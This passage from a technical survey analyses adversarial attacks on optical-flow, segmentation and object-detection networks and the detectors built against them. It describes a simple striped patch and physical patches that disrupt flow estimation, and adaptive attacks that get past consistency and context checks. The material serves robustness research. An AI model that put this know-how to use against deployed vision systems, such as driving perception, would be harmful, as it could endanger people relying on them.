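FlowNet (2015), the first flow network trained end to end, came in two versions. FlowNetC has a correlation layer, while FlowNetS stacks the two frames and estimates motion with an ordinary encoder-decoder. SpyNet (2017), like FlowNetS, has no correlation layer. It uses a spatial pyramid, estimating motion on small copies of the frames and refining the estimate on larger ones. PWC-Net (2018) combines a pyramid with correlation layers, and RAFT (2020) compares every position in one frame with every position in the other.

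### A patch that reverses motion

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, published the first patch attack on these networks. They pasted the same circular patch at the same place in both frames, as if it were stuck to the windscreen, so the true motion inside it was zero. They then optimised the patch $p$ to reverse the flow elsewhere:

$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(u,v)\cdot(\tilde u,\tilde v)}{\|(u,v)\|\,\|(\tilde u,\tilde v)\|}\right]$$

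Here $(u,v)$ is the network's flow on the original frames and $(\tilde u,\tilde v)$ is its flow with the patch. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 when the motion is fully reversed. The average covers frames, patch locations and small changes in rotation and scale, so one patch has to work across all of them. As in Nakka and Salzmann's attack, the reference is the network's own output.

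On the KITTI 2015 driving dataset, a 25×25 patch covering 0.1% of the image doubled FlowNetC's EPE from 14.56 to 29.07, and a 153×153 patch raised it to 95.32. The larger patch raised the EPE of FlowNet2, a stack of several FlowNets, from 11.90 to 59.58. The EPE of the three pyramid networks changed little, with PWC-Net's, for example, rising from 11.03 to 12.52.

Most of FlowNetC's errors were outside the patch. In a second test, a patch trained on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net raised FlowNetC's endpoint error (EPE) to 86.12, or to 80.69 when Ranjan and colleagues excluded the patch area. The same patch had almost no effect on two older methods that don't use a trained network. A printed version placed in front of a real camera also disrupted FlowNetC.

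Ranjan and colleagues attributed the weakness to the encoder-decoder design, which both vulnerable networks share. They fed the networks two identical copies of a random-noise image, for which the correct flow is zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the patch's influence covered the whole feature map by the end of the encoder, and the decoder's upsampling layers amplified it. But upsampling layers also amplified the activations in PWC-Net, which was robust, so amplification alone cannot be the cause. The encoder-decoders were also larger, with 39 and 162 million parameters, while the pyramids had between 1.2 and 12.2 million.

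### Testing the encoder-decoder explanation

In *What Causes Optical Flow Networks to be Vulnerable to Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) found that FlowNetS is less fragile than FlowNetC. FlowNetS is an encoder-decoder with no pyramid and no correlation layer, and Ranjan and colleagues had not tested it on its own. If their explanation were right, it should be as fragile as FlowNetC. A 102×102 patch raised FlowNetC's worst-case EPE from 11.50 to 52.66, but raised that of FlowNetS only from 14.33 to 17.35.

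"Worst case" here means that they moved the patch across each image in steps of 25 pixels, kept the highest error for each image and averaged these errors. Ranjan and colleagues had used one random location per image, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. They had also mistakenly scaled the input colours of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from the way these networks were trained. Correcting the scaling lowered the worst-case EPE in the new test from 94.51 to 52.66 for FlowNetC and from 27.59 to 12.40 for FlowNet2. About half of the patch's effect on FlowNetC and most of its effect on FlowNet2 therefore came from the wrong scaling.

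The table gives the EPE for 102×102 patches, with the correct scaling. The last two columns are for a hand-made striped patch, which the next sections explain. Robust FlowNetC is a modified network described below.

| Network | Correlation layer | No patch | Optimised patch, worst location | Striped patch, median location | Striped patch, worst location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Yes | 11.50 | 52.66 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
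| FlowNetS | No | 14.33 | 17.35 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | Yes | 10.07 | 12.40 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | No | 24.26 | 27.47 | 23.28 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | Yes | 12.55 | 18.08 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | Yes | 5.86 | 8.48 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| Robust FlowNetC | Yes | 9.95 | 12.16 | 9.60 | 13.08 |

FlowNetC's fragility is specific to this kind of attack. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) compared FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT on rendered scenes with varying noise, defocus and other ordinary disturbances. The three had nearly the same average endpoint error (10.7, 10.3 and 10.3) and almost identical sensitivity to each disturbance.

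### Following the attack through FlowNetC

In FlowNetC, the encoder's features reach the later layers both through the correlation layer and through a bypass around it. Schrodi and colleagues tested each route by replacing its features. They pasted a patch of random noise into the frames, ran the network and stored its features. Then they put the adversarial patch in the same place, ran the network again and swapped in the stored features at one point in the network.

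Without replacement, the average EPE was 25.95, lower than the worst-case figure because the patch locations were random. Replacing the output of the correlation layer cut it to 12.67, close to the error with no patch, and replacing the encoder features just before that layer cut it to 11.31. When the bypass was replaced, the error rose to 28.36.

The attack therefore does its damage through the correlation layer. The maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far attacked features differ from normal ones, also rose from 0.246 before the layer to 3.331 after it, but it stayed about the same in PWC-Net and RAFT.

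Schrodi and colleagues call the correlation layer the root cause, but the swap shows only that the attack works through that layer. The fault could be in the layer itself or in the features it receives. PWC-Net and RAFT also have correlation layers and are far less vulnerable, which suggests the fault is in the features.

### The aperture problem

A person watching a striped surface through a small hole can't tell how far it has moved, because a shift by one full repeat of the pattern looks the same as no shift. Movement along the stripes is also invisible. Vision researchers call this the aperture problem. Seeing the surface's edge or another distinctive feature resolves it, and a wider hole can bring one into view.

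In a correlation layer, the aperture is the receptive field of each feature vector. It is only 31×31 pixels in FlowNetC, compared with 106×106 in RAFT and 631×631 at PWC-Net's first correlation layer. Schrodi and colleagues noticed that the optimised patches were full of repeating patterns. They proposed that many positions inside the patch therefore match one another, producing a large region of strong but ambiguous correlation values. In their explanation, later layers then spread this signal over the surrounding image.

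If so, an attacker shouldn't need to optimise anything. At 102×102 pixels, a disc of black and white vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, doubled FlowNetC's EPE at the median location when pasted into both frames. It raised the worst-case EPE to 46.12, not far below the optimised patch's 52.66.

The arithmetic shows why these stripes are so hard for FlowNetC. The pattern repeats every four pixels. The encoder halves the resolution three times before the correlation layer, so neighbouring feature vectors are eight pixels apart, which is exactly two repeats. Wherever a 31-pixel receptive field fits inside the patch, the encoder receives the same input and should produce the same vector $h$. For every displacement that stays within this region, the correlation is then

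$$c(i,d)=h\cdot h$$

and there is no peak to find.

The effect of patch size fits this account. A 25×25 patch, which is smaller than the receptive field, left FlowNetC's median EPE almost unchanged at 11.66. The median rose to 15.81 for patches 51 pixels wide, 23.41 for 102 and 30.97 for 153. However, the 25×25 patch could raise the error to 16.66 at the worst location, so partial overlap can do some harm.

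The stripes did more damage than the optimised patch to FlowNetS and much more to FlowNet2, whose worst-case EPE was 21.63 with stripes and 12.40 with the optimised patch. The optimisation evidently missed stronger patches, perhaps because it targeted the direction of the flow rather than the EPE. FlowNet2's first stage is a FlowNetC, so some weakness to stripes is expected. FlowNetS still did far better than FlowNetC under both attacks.

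### Changing the encoder and the training

Schrodi and colleagues tested this explanation by building Robust FlowNetC. It keeps the correlation layer but has four convolutional layers, instead of one, at each resolution before that layer. They also replaced the 5×5 filters with 3×3 filters. These changes enlarged the receptive field before matching from 31 to 103 pixels, about the same as RAFT's.

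The optimised patch now raised the worst-case EPE only from 9.95 to 12.16, and the stripes raised it to 13.08. Gradient masking can't explain the result with the stripes, because nobody used gradients to make them. The network usually predicted the right motion when the patch moved between frames, but it misjudged rotations.

Robust FlowNetC also had a new training procedure, borrowed from RAFT, with a different optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentations. Schrodi and colleagues expected this to help because they reasoned that the patch only makes matching harder, which a better-trained network should handle better. The main comparison therefore changes two things at once.

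Their ablation partly separates the effect of receptive field size from that of retraining. They built versions of the encoder with receptive fields of 19, 31, 47, 75, 87 and 103 pixels and plotted the worst-case error of each alongside that of the original FlowNetC. Wider fields generally gave lower errors. The 31-pixel version, which has the original encoder's layout, was more vulnerable than the 19- and 47-pixel versions even though it was apparently retrained with the new procedure, so retraining alone evidently wasn't enough.

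The same plot shows that receptive field size isn't the whole explanation. The error had local peaks at 31 and 87 pixels, the receptive field sizes of the two versions with 5×5 filters. These versions were more vulnerable than the 19-pixel and 75-pixel versions, respectively. Depth or filter size must also matter, or the networks with larger filters may have trained less well.

A test with dilation comes closer to isolating the receptive field, because dilation adds no layers or weights. With a dilation rate of 8, the worst-case EPE was 23.4 under an optimised 102×102 patch and 23.32 under a patch of random noise. Optimising the patch therefore made almost no difference, and the error it still caused was probably due to its covering part of the scene. However, this version was much less accurate, with an EPE of 18.81 on unpatched frames, so adding layers is the better remedy.

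If the explanation is right, a large enough patch should also defeat the networks with wider receptive fields. A patch on Robust FlowNetC would have to be about 340 pixels wide to span the same fraction of the receptive field as a 102-pixel patch does on FlowNetC, and the largest patch tested was 153 pixels wide.

### What a wider field doesn't prevent

Widening the receptive field before matching protects against patches but not against faint perturbations of the whole image. Schrodi and colleagues attacked every network in their comparison with an iterative version of FGSM at budgets from 0.002 to 0.02 (roughly 0.5/255 to 5/255). All of them failed badly, including Robust FlowNetC. Such an attack can disturb matching everywhere at once, so its effect doesn't have to spread from one place to another. At the largest budget, it could also push the flow towards a target the attacker chose,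 such as the motion from a different scene.

A single perturbation meant to work on every pair of frames was much less effective at the same size limit. In segmentation, by contrast, Metzen and colleagues found single perturbations that worked on most images. The universal perturbations for Robust FlowNetC and PWC-Net contained visible repeating patterns, so ambiguity in matching still seems to be the easiest weakness to exploit, even in networks with wide receptive fields. The perturbations did the most harm in dark, uniform areas such as shadows, where there is little else to match.

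In nearly all these tests, the attacker's pattern stayed the same between the two frames. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a physical attack that uses infrared light and displays precomputed patterns dynamically. A pattern that changes between frames could break the match instead of making it ambiguous, and a wider receptive field might not help against that. Similarly, *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) points out that, for ordinary image corruptions, tests designed for single images miss failures caused by differences between the frames.

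RAFT, from 2020, is the newest network in the patch comparison. Most of its successors still use some form of matching, so the striped patch would be a quick and easy way to test them.

### Upsampling in the decoder

Ranjan and colleagues had also noticed grid-like artefacts in the upsampling layers, and segmentation decoders have similar layers. Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper argue in *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (2023) that these layers use too little context, which makes dense prediction networks less stable.

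Their argument comes from signal processing. The simplest way to double the length of a row of $N$ values $I_j$ is to insert a zero after each one. The discrete Fourier transform of the longer row is

$$F^{\mathrm{up}}_k=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}e^{-2\pi\mathrm{i}\,jk/N}\,I_j,\qquad k=0,\dots,2N-1$$

This expression repeats after $N$ steps, so the longer row contains the original spectrum twice. The second copy is an artefact, a fine pattern that was never in the data. Removing it perfectly requires a filter shaped like the sinc function, $\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$, whose ripples shrink with distance but never end. A small filter can only roughly approximate this shape.

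A transposed convolution, the usual learned method of upsampling, inserts zeros between the input values and then applies a trained filter. When it doubles the resolution with a 2×2 filter, each output value depends on a single input position. With a 3×3 filter, each output value depends on one, two or four positions, and this unevenness leaves a grid pattern in the output. With an 11×11 filter, each depends on 25 to 36 positions, so the contributions are more even and the network has more context for filling in detail.

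Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on Pascal VOC by changing only the upsampling in a network with a ConvNeXt encoder and a U-Net-like decoder. The best-performing design added a parallel 3×3 filter to the 11×11 one to preserve local detail. They also tried pixel shuffle, which rearranges values from different channels into a larger map, and nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each value to its new neighbours. The table gives mIoU in percent, with SegPGD at a budget of 8/255.

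| Upsampling method | Clean | 3 iterations | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution, 2×2 | 78.5 | 23.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Transposed convolution, 11×11 with 3×3 | 79.3 | 27.5 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Pixel shuffle | 78.5 | 23.1 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 78.4 | 22.8 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

The larger filter improved clean accuracy slightly and gained 4.4 points against the weakest of these attacks. After 100 iterations, only 0.3 points of that gain remained, and both pixel shuffle and nearest-neighbour interpolation did better than the larger filter. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because pixel shuffle should produce some of the worst artefacts. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that large filters strictly outperform pixel shuffle, but their comparison in the main paper stops at 20 iterations. Upsampling artefacts may make the first steps of an attack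 easier, but removing them leaves the network almost as vulnerable to a longer attack.

Their second hypothesis was that the extra context helps only during upsampling. When they enlarged the decoder's ordinary convolutions to 7×7 and kept the 2×2 upsampling, mIoU after 20 iterations fell from 5.5% to 3.2%. They take this as proof of the hypothesis. But the 7×7 layers came in a different kind of block, with different normalisation and activation functions, so filter size was not the only change. Within the new block, increasing the filter size from 7×7 to 11×11 lowered mIoU from 3.2% to 2.2% with small upsampling filters and raised it from 1.9% to 2.3% with large ones, so the type of block seems to matter more than its filter size.

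Changing the encoder had a bigger effect than changing the upsampling. SLaK, whose filters measure up to 51×51, reached 8.5% after 20 iterations with the basic 2×2 upsampling, compared with 5.5% for ConvNeXt and 5.0% for ResNet-50. After 40 iterations, the scores were 6.2%, 4.4% and 4.0%. Encoders that used more context were therefore slightly more robust to whole-image attacks, although the encoders also differ in other ways and all the scores are very low.

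The artefacts are easier to see in image restoration, where the output is an image. Under attack, the deblurring network NAFNet produced obvious grid patterns with its usual pixel shuffle. After 20 iterations of PGD, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is better, was 5.95 decibels with pixel shuffle and 9.55 with the 11×11 upsampling. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.50 and 0.33 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, so the image was badly damaged either way. Among the adversarially trained versions, pixel shuffle did better than the 11×11 filter, at 12.73 decibels compared with 10.92, but a 7×7 filter did best, at 13.31.

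### Stereo and single-image depth

Stereo networks estimate depth by matching the left and right images from a pair of cameras. They output disparity, the horizontal shift of each point between the two views, which is larger for nearer objects. Wong and colleagues showed in 2021 that faint perturbations can badly disrupt these networks, but this result alone doesn't identify a cause.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested upsampling as a possible cause of vulnerability in STTR-light, a transformer-based stereo network, by enlarging the upsampling filters in its feature extractor. After ten iterations of PGD at 8/255, the average error was 4.08 pixels with the original 3×3 filters, 4.05 with 7×7 and 3×3 filters in parallel, and 4.03 with 11×11 and 3×3. A 7×7 filter alone raised the error to 4.29. Since the error without an attack was about 0.49, upsampling accounts for almost none of the damage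 in this network. The 0.05-pixel improvement is better read as a negative result than as an extension of their findings to another task, which is how they describe it.

The aperture problem is a more plausible cause in stereo. A stereo network matches pixels along a horizontal line, and vertical stripes repeat along that line. Schrodi and colleagues tested only optical flow, so testing this idea would still require trying a striped patch on stereo networks with a range of receptive fields.

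Depth estimation from a single image doesn't involve matching two views, so ambiguous matches can't explain why attacks on it succeed. Schrodi and colleagues group it with segmentation, as a task in which the output depends directly on features of one image.

### How wide context can help flow and harm segmentation

The results for flow and segmentation are easier to reconcile given where context enters the network. FlowNetC has a small receptive field before matching and a large one after it. The small receptive field makes the correlation ambiguous inside the patch, and the later layers spread the error to the rest of the image, much as segmentation networks with wide context do. Enlarging the receptive field before matching helps because it removes the error at its source, leaving the later layers with little to spread.

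Segmentation and optical flow also use context differently. A segmentation network uses distant content as evidence about a pixel's class, so misleading content there can change its prediction. In optical flow, most pixels have good local evidence in the matching spot in the other frame, and context mainly helps the network choose between similar matches.

PWC-Net has a receptive field of 631 pixels, so a patch could in principle alter feature vectors far away from it and disturb their matches, yet the network was fairly robust to the patches. One possible reason is that a patch that looks the same in both frames changes both sets of features in similar ways, so the correct match still scores highly. No experiment has tested this directly.

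The attacks on flow were also weaker in that each patch had to work on any pair of frames, whereas the distance test and the corner-patch experiments in segmentation optimised a new perturbation for every image. In segmentation, universal patches of about the same relative size did little harm to most of the networks that Nakka and Salzmann tested, including some that the image-specific attacks easily defeated. PWC-Net and RAFT might therefore look less robust against a patch optimised for one pair of frames and scored only on distant pixels.

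## Spatial consistency and the detection of attacks

The spatial consistency account is based on the disagreement between a network's predictions for overlapping crops of an attacked image, which Xiao and colleagues also used to detect attacks. It is harder to establish whether this disagreement helps explain why networks are vulnerable.

### Disagreement at one pixel

To measure the disagreement at a pixel $m$, Xiao and colleagues segment $K$ random crops that contain it and let each crop vote for one class. If $V_m[j]$ is the share of votes for class $j$, the pixel's self-entropy is

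$$H(m)=-\sum_j V_m[j]\,\log V_m[j]$$

Suppose ten crops contain the pixel. If the network labels it road in all ten, the only non-zero share is 1, so the entropy is 0. If the label is road in five crops and pavement in the other five, the entropy is $-2\times0.5\log0.5\approx0.69$. A 9–1 split gives 0.33, and ten different labels give 2.30, the maximum for ten crops.

In clean images, the entropy was high mainly along object borders, where the label is hard to predict and the surroundings can change the prediction. Attacked images had higher entropy overall.

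### From disagreement to a detector

The detector compares pairs of crops instead of counting votes at every pixel:

1. Cut a 512×512 crop at a random position, and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The two crops then share between 77% and 88% of their area.
2. Segment each crop separately and keep the labels in the shared area.
3. Compute the mIoU between the two sets of labels.
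4. Repeat this for $K$ pairs and average the results.
5. Flag the image as attacked if the average is below a threshold. On Cityscapes, the threshold was the lowest value found among a set of clean images.

The mIoU in step 3 compares two predictions, so it needs no reference labels. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of shared pixels that the first crop assigns to class $i$ and the second to class $j$, and $n_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the number of classes that appear in both, then

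$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{n_{\mathrm{cls}}}\sum_i\frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij}+\sum_j n_{ji}-n_{ii}}$$

For example, two crops might share 100 pixels, of which the network labels 50 as road in both crops, 30 as car in both, and 20 as road in one crop and car in the other. The intersection over union is then 50/70 for road and 30/50 for car, so the mIoU is 0.66.

Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on 500 validation images from each of two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They attacked two convolutional networks from 2017, DLA and a small DRN, both trained on 512-pixel crops. The attacks were dense adversary generation and Houdini, a 2017 method with a loss designed for structured outputs. With each attack, they tried to replace the whole label map with an unrelated one, such as a drawing of Hello Kitty, a single class everywhere, or a real street without cars.

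They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the tests with 512-pixel crops, the AUROC was at least 0.91 with one pair of crops and between 0.98 and 1.00 with five or more. Crops of random size between 384 and 512 pixels worked about as well. The researchers avoided smaller crops because these make the labels less accurate even on clean images.

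### An attacker who knows about the crops

Xiao and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the crop check and on a simpler detector that blurs the image and checks whether the labels change. The blur detector was nearly as accurate as the crop check until they added the blur to the attacked network as an extra first layer. Its AUROC then fell sharply and in several tests reached 0, which means that the attacked images looked more consistent than the clean ones.

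The adaptive attack on the crop check uses $K$ new random crops in every iteration. It adds up the gradients from the whole image and the crops, and pushes each crop towards the matching part of the target label map. The attack could make a root-mean-square change of up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 15/255), which is large for an attack on the whole image. The search ran for up to 300 iterations, about three times as many as the ordinary attack needed.

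On Cityscapes, the AUROC was still at least 0.99 when the detector used five or more pairs. On BDD100K, the lowest AUROC with 50 pairs was 0.93. Xiao and colleagues attribute this robustness to there being too many possible crops for the attacker to cover them all.

Randomness alone is weak protection, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random choices, as this attack does. The number of possible crops also overstates the difficulty if neighbouring crops give similar gradients. Some details suggest that the search could have been stronger. The version based on dense adversary generation stops as soon as the perturbation reaches the size limit, whereas PGD would keep searching inside it. Xiao and colleagues also don't report raising the limit until the detector failed. It must fail at some limit, because an attacker who could change the image completely could substitute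 a clean photograph of another street. Finding that limit would have shown how much larger a perturbation an attacker needs to get past the crop check. Apparently no one has since published a stronger attack designed for this check.

### Attacks on part of the scene

All these attacks changed nearly the entire label map. The crop check did much worse when Nakka and Salzmann ran it on their own attacks, several of which changed only the labels of vehicles and people. They compared it with a 2019 method that generates an image from the predicted labels and measures how much that image differs from the input, and with their own detector, explained in the next part. The table gives the range of AUROC over four networks (FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet) on Cityscapes.

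| What the attack perturbs | What it tries to change | Crop check | Image generated from labels | Mahalanobis, whole image | Mahalanobis, each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | All labels | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Universal patch, 2.3% of image | All labels | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.89–0.98 |
| All static scenery | Moving objects | 0.57–0.61 | 0.69–0.76 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.87–0.92 |
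| A few rectangles of scenery | Moving objects | 0.50–0.59 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.82–0.94 |

Nakka and Salzmann used 50 pairs of 256×256-pixel crops, half the width of those Xiao and colleagues had used. Crop size probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, because the same small crops gave 0.89 to 1.00 when the attack covered the whole image, though it may have made the clean images less consistent and so harder to tell from attacked ones. The images were also only 1024×512 pixels, half the usual width and height, so each crop covered one eighth of the scene, the same share as a 512-pixel crop of a full-size Cityscapes image. Repeating the test with larger crops would show whether crop size lowered the scores.

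Nakka and Salzmann's explanation is that a local attack leaves most crops looking much like clean ones, so the check works well only when a large share of pixels is wrong. Their supplementary results don't quite fit this. A patch covering 9% of the image changed 18% of FCN's labels, and the check detected it with an AUROC of 0.99. A patch covering 4% changed 71% of PSANet's labels, but the AUROC was only 0.69.

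Another possible reason is that the check compares the crops with each other and never with the full-image prediction. If a patch changes the labels of distant pixels, two neighbouring crops that leave out the patch may both label those pixels correctly, so they agree and the image passes even though the full-image prediction is wrong. Nearly half of randomly placed crops would miss a centred patch covering 2.3% of the image. Comparing each crop with the full-image prediction would be an easy way to close this gap, but it would also cause more disagreement on clean images, because a crop always removes some context.

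The crop check's performance also depended on the size of the perturbation. When the attack could change all the static scenery, it made PSPNet mislabel 14% of the pixels in the image at each of three strengths. Yet the check's AUROC rose from 0.48 with a maximum colour change of 0.01 to 0.52 at 0.05 and 0.88 at 0.20. PSANet and DANet showed almost the same pattern, so the check responded to something other than the number of wrong labels. A strong perturbation may also damage the labels of the scenery itself in crops, since the attack's second loss term protects those labels only in the full image.

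These supplementary figures should be read as rough, since they sometimes disagree with the main table. For the same patch on FCN, for example, the crop check's AUROC is 0.71 in one and 0.82 in the other.

### Looking at features instead of labels

The detector that Nakka and Salzmann propose needs only one pass through the network. It checks whether the features inside the network look like those of any class it normally sees. For each layer $\ell$, they use training images to compute the average feature vector $\mu_c^\ell$ of every class $c$, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma^\ell$ that all classes share. The score at position $j$ is

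$$C(X_j^\ell)=\max_c\,-\big(X_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\big)^{\top}\big(\Sigma^\ell\big)^{-1}\big(X_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\big)$$

where $X_j^\ell$ is the feature vector there. This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, a distance that takes the normal spread of each feature into account. A deviation of 6 in a feature with a standard deviation of 2 adds 9 to the squared distance. With a standard deviation of 6, it would add only 1.

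Each position gets one score from each of five to seven layers. A logistic regression uses a weighted sum of these scores to predict whether an attack caused the network's label at that position. A second logistic regression predicts whether the whole image was attacked, using the sum of each layer's scores over all positions.

Indirect attacks make the pixel-level task difficult because the mislabelled pixels keep their original colours. The detector still reached 0.82 to 0.98 on the three localised attacks. Its lowest results were 0.67 on PSANet and 0.68 on DANet, for whole-image attacks that changed 92% and 82% of the labels respectively.

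The comparison with the crop check is uneven because the crop check needs only clean images to set its threshold, whereas the logistic regressions learned from attacked images. Nakka and Salzmann trained the regressions on 80% of their data and tested them on the rest. If they used the same 150 images as in their other targeted attacks, only 30 were left for testing, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The attacker also knew nothing about the detector. Nakka and Salzmann call one of their attacks adaptive only because it chooses the best places to perturb. An attacker with white-box access could add the Mahalanobis distance to the loss and search for features that look normal for the wrong class.

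In one test, each position in the feature maps of PSPNet and PSANet was assigned to its nearest class, layer by layer. For clean images, these assignments looked much like the final labels. For attacked images, they were completely wrong in the layer that gathers context, and in the last layers they moved towards the attacker's labels. This fits the explanation that the error spreads through the context layer, although the evidence is a handful of example images.

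### Checking whether the scene makes sense

Another kind of detector checks whether the predicted objects usually appear together. If an attack makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the zebra crossing beside it can reveal the attack, because zebra crossings seldom appear with speed limit signs. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them.

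The system uses four relations: between regions of the same object, between different objects, between an object and the background, and between an object and the whole scene. It links all the proposed regions in a graph, and each region updates its features using information from the others. Learned gates control how much information each region receives. The gate values and the region's own features form its context profile. For each class, the system trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the profiles of clean objects. If the object detector mislabels a region, the region's profile goes to the autoencoder for the wrong class, which reconstructs it badly, and the large error reveals the attack.

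The AUROC ranged from 0.869 to 0.989 across six kinds of attack on Pascal VOC and COCO, a larger dataset of everyday scenes. The regions' own features accounted for much of this, giving 0.810 to 0.976 without the gate values. The gates helped most when false alarms had to be rare. In a test with 1,000 attacked stop signs, the full system detected 54% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 33% without the gates. At a rate of 10%, the figures were 93% and 91%.

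The attacker in these tests could change only one object or one background region, and didn't try to avoid the check. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) removed both restrictions. Gradients don't pass between the object detector and the separate autoencoders, so the attack couldn't optimise everything at once. It first perturbs the image to get the wrong label, then looks for a small change to the context profiles that would lower the reconstruction error. Finally, it perturbs the image again so that the network produces both the wrong label and the altered profiles.

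The table below shows the results for changing an object's class with a budget of 10 (presumably 10/255). The threshold was set so that 10% of clean images would raise a false alarm, and the last column is the product of the other two.

| Dataset | Attack | Fooled the object detector | Of these, passed the check | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Ordinary | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19% |
| Pascal VOC | Adaptive | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% |
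| COCO | Ordinary | 93.1% | 11.9% | 11% |
| COCO | Adaptive | 86.9% | 83.7% | 73% |

The attack needed neither the defender's network nor its training data. Yin and colleagues trained their own copy of the network on Pascal VOC and optimised the attack on that copy, and 92% of the successful attacks passed the check. Restricting the perturbation to the target object lowered the fooling rate to 66.7%, but 88.7% of the successful attacks still passed.

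In some images, the attack also changed the predicted labels around the target object to match its false label. When the attack made the network label a car as a television, the network labelled part of the car park as a table. When it made the network label a car as a bicycle, the network also predicted a person on top of it. The attack succeeded less often in images with many objects, perhaps because more labels then have to be consistent with each other.

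*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) describes how an attacker can plan such changes in advance, without access to the target system. The attacker counts how often classes appear together in a set of ordinary images, lists the objects in the picture, and uses the counts to choose false labels that normally appear together. The attack counts as successful only if the chosen object gets its false label and the list of detected objects passes the context check.

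A plausible result may be even easier to produce in segmentation. Relabelling every car as the nearest background class leaves an empty street, an ordinary scene that a check on the predicted scene alone would be unlikely to reject. The crop check is better suited to this case because it doesn't depend on whether the labels are plausible. When Xiao and colleagues used a real street without cars as the target, the crop check detected the attack almost every time.

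### Uncertainty in newer networks

The networks in all these tests date from 2018 or earlier. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) tests a different detector on newer networks, including the transformers SETR and SegFormer. It doesn't repeat the crop check, but it points out that the check was evaluated only on attacks aimed at a preset label map.

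Their detector also uses entropy, but it measures how uncertain the network is about each pixel in a single pass:

$$E_z=-\frac{1}{\log|C|}\sum_{y\in C}p(y\mid x)_z\,\log p(y\mid x)_z$$

Here $z$ is the pixel and $C$ is the set of classes. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a pixel whose predicted probability is split evenly between two of 19 classes scores 0.24. One version of the detector only thresholds the average entropy. Others learn from additional summary values or the whole entropy map.

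Detection accuracy averaged 89.36% across five networks and a wide range of attacks on Cityscapes, with the threshold chosen afterwards to give the best result. Attacks that removed only cars or pedestrians were fairly easy to detect in DeepLabv3+, with AUROC between 0.80 and 1.00. The crop check had done badly on attacks with a similar aim, but those attacks perturbed only the scenery, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

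The entropy detector did poorly against an iterated, untargeted version of FGSM, even though that attack was strong. The attack made DeepLabv3+ assign a few classes to large areas, often with high confidence, so the wrong predictions often had low entropy. Detection was also harder on the transformers, where the attacks tended to change fewer labels. Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did would naturally adapt the attack by adding a reward for confident predictions.

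### Cause or trace

Inconsistency between crops could be a cause of vulnerability. If so, networks whose labels on clean images depend more on the crop should be easier to attack, and training a network to give consistent labels across crops should make it more robust. Alternatively, the inconsistency may arise only because attackers optimise each perturbation for one full image.

The results with blurring favour the second view. Blurring exposed ordinary attacks about as well as cropping did, even though it leaves all of the context in place. Xie and colleagues had likewise restored nearly all of a network's accuracy by shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation. Almost any change the attacker didn't plan for, including cropping, seems able to weaken a perturbation. Xiao and colleagues' perturbations also rarely worked on other networks, which is consistent with this.

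Even the disagreement between crops may have little to do with context. The two crops in a pair share most of their area and differ only in strips up to 64 pixels wide. Shifting a crop also changes how its pixels line up with the network's internal grid, whose points are several pixels apart. This change in alignment alone might weaken a finely tuned perturbation. Shifting the crops only by multiples of the grid spacing would test this idea by keeping the alignment fixed, but no one seems to have tried it.

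The localised attacks are also evidence against inconsistency as a cause. PSPNet mislabelled 14% of the pixels in images that the crop check could not distinguish from clean ones, so an attack can succeed without any disagreement that the check can measure. This evidence is limited because the check misses cases where two crops agree with each other but both contradict the full prediction.

The main evidence against this view is the adaptive attack by Xiao and colleagues, which included crops in its search, yet the labels still disagreed. If that search was close to the best possible, the need to fool every crop does restrict the attacker, and the disagreement isn't only a by-product of using one image. But the crop check has been tested only against its inventors' own attack, and the check on context between objects also looked strong until Yin and colleagues designed an attack for it.

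A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same network, one with an added penalty for disagreement between crops, and attack both on full images with a strong method such as SEA. If the copy trained with the penalty were more robust, that would be the first good evidence that inconsistency is a cause of vulnerability. It would not show whether the penalty worked by making the network rely less on distant context.

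## Whether many outputs and structured inference protect a network

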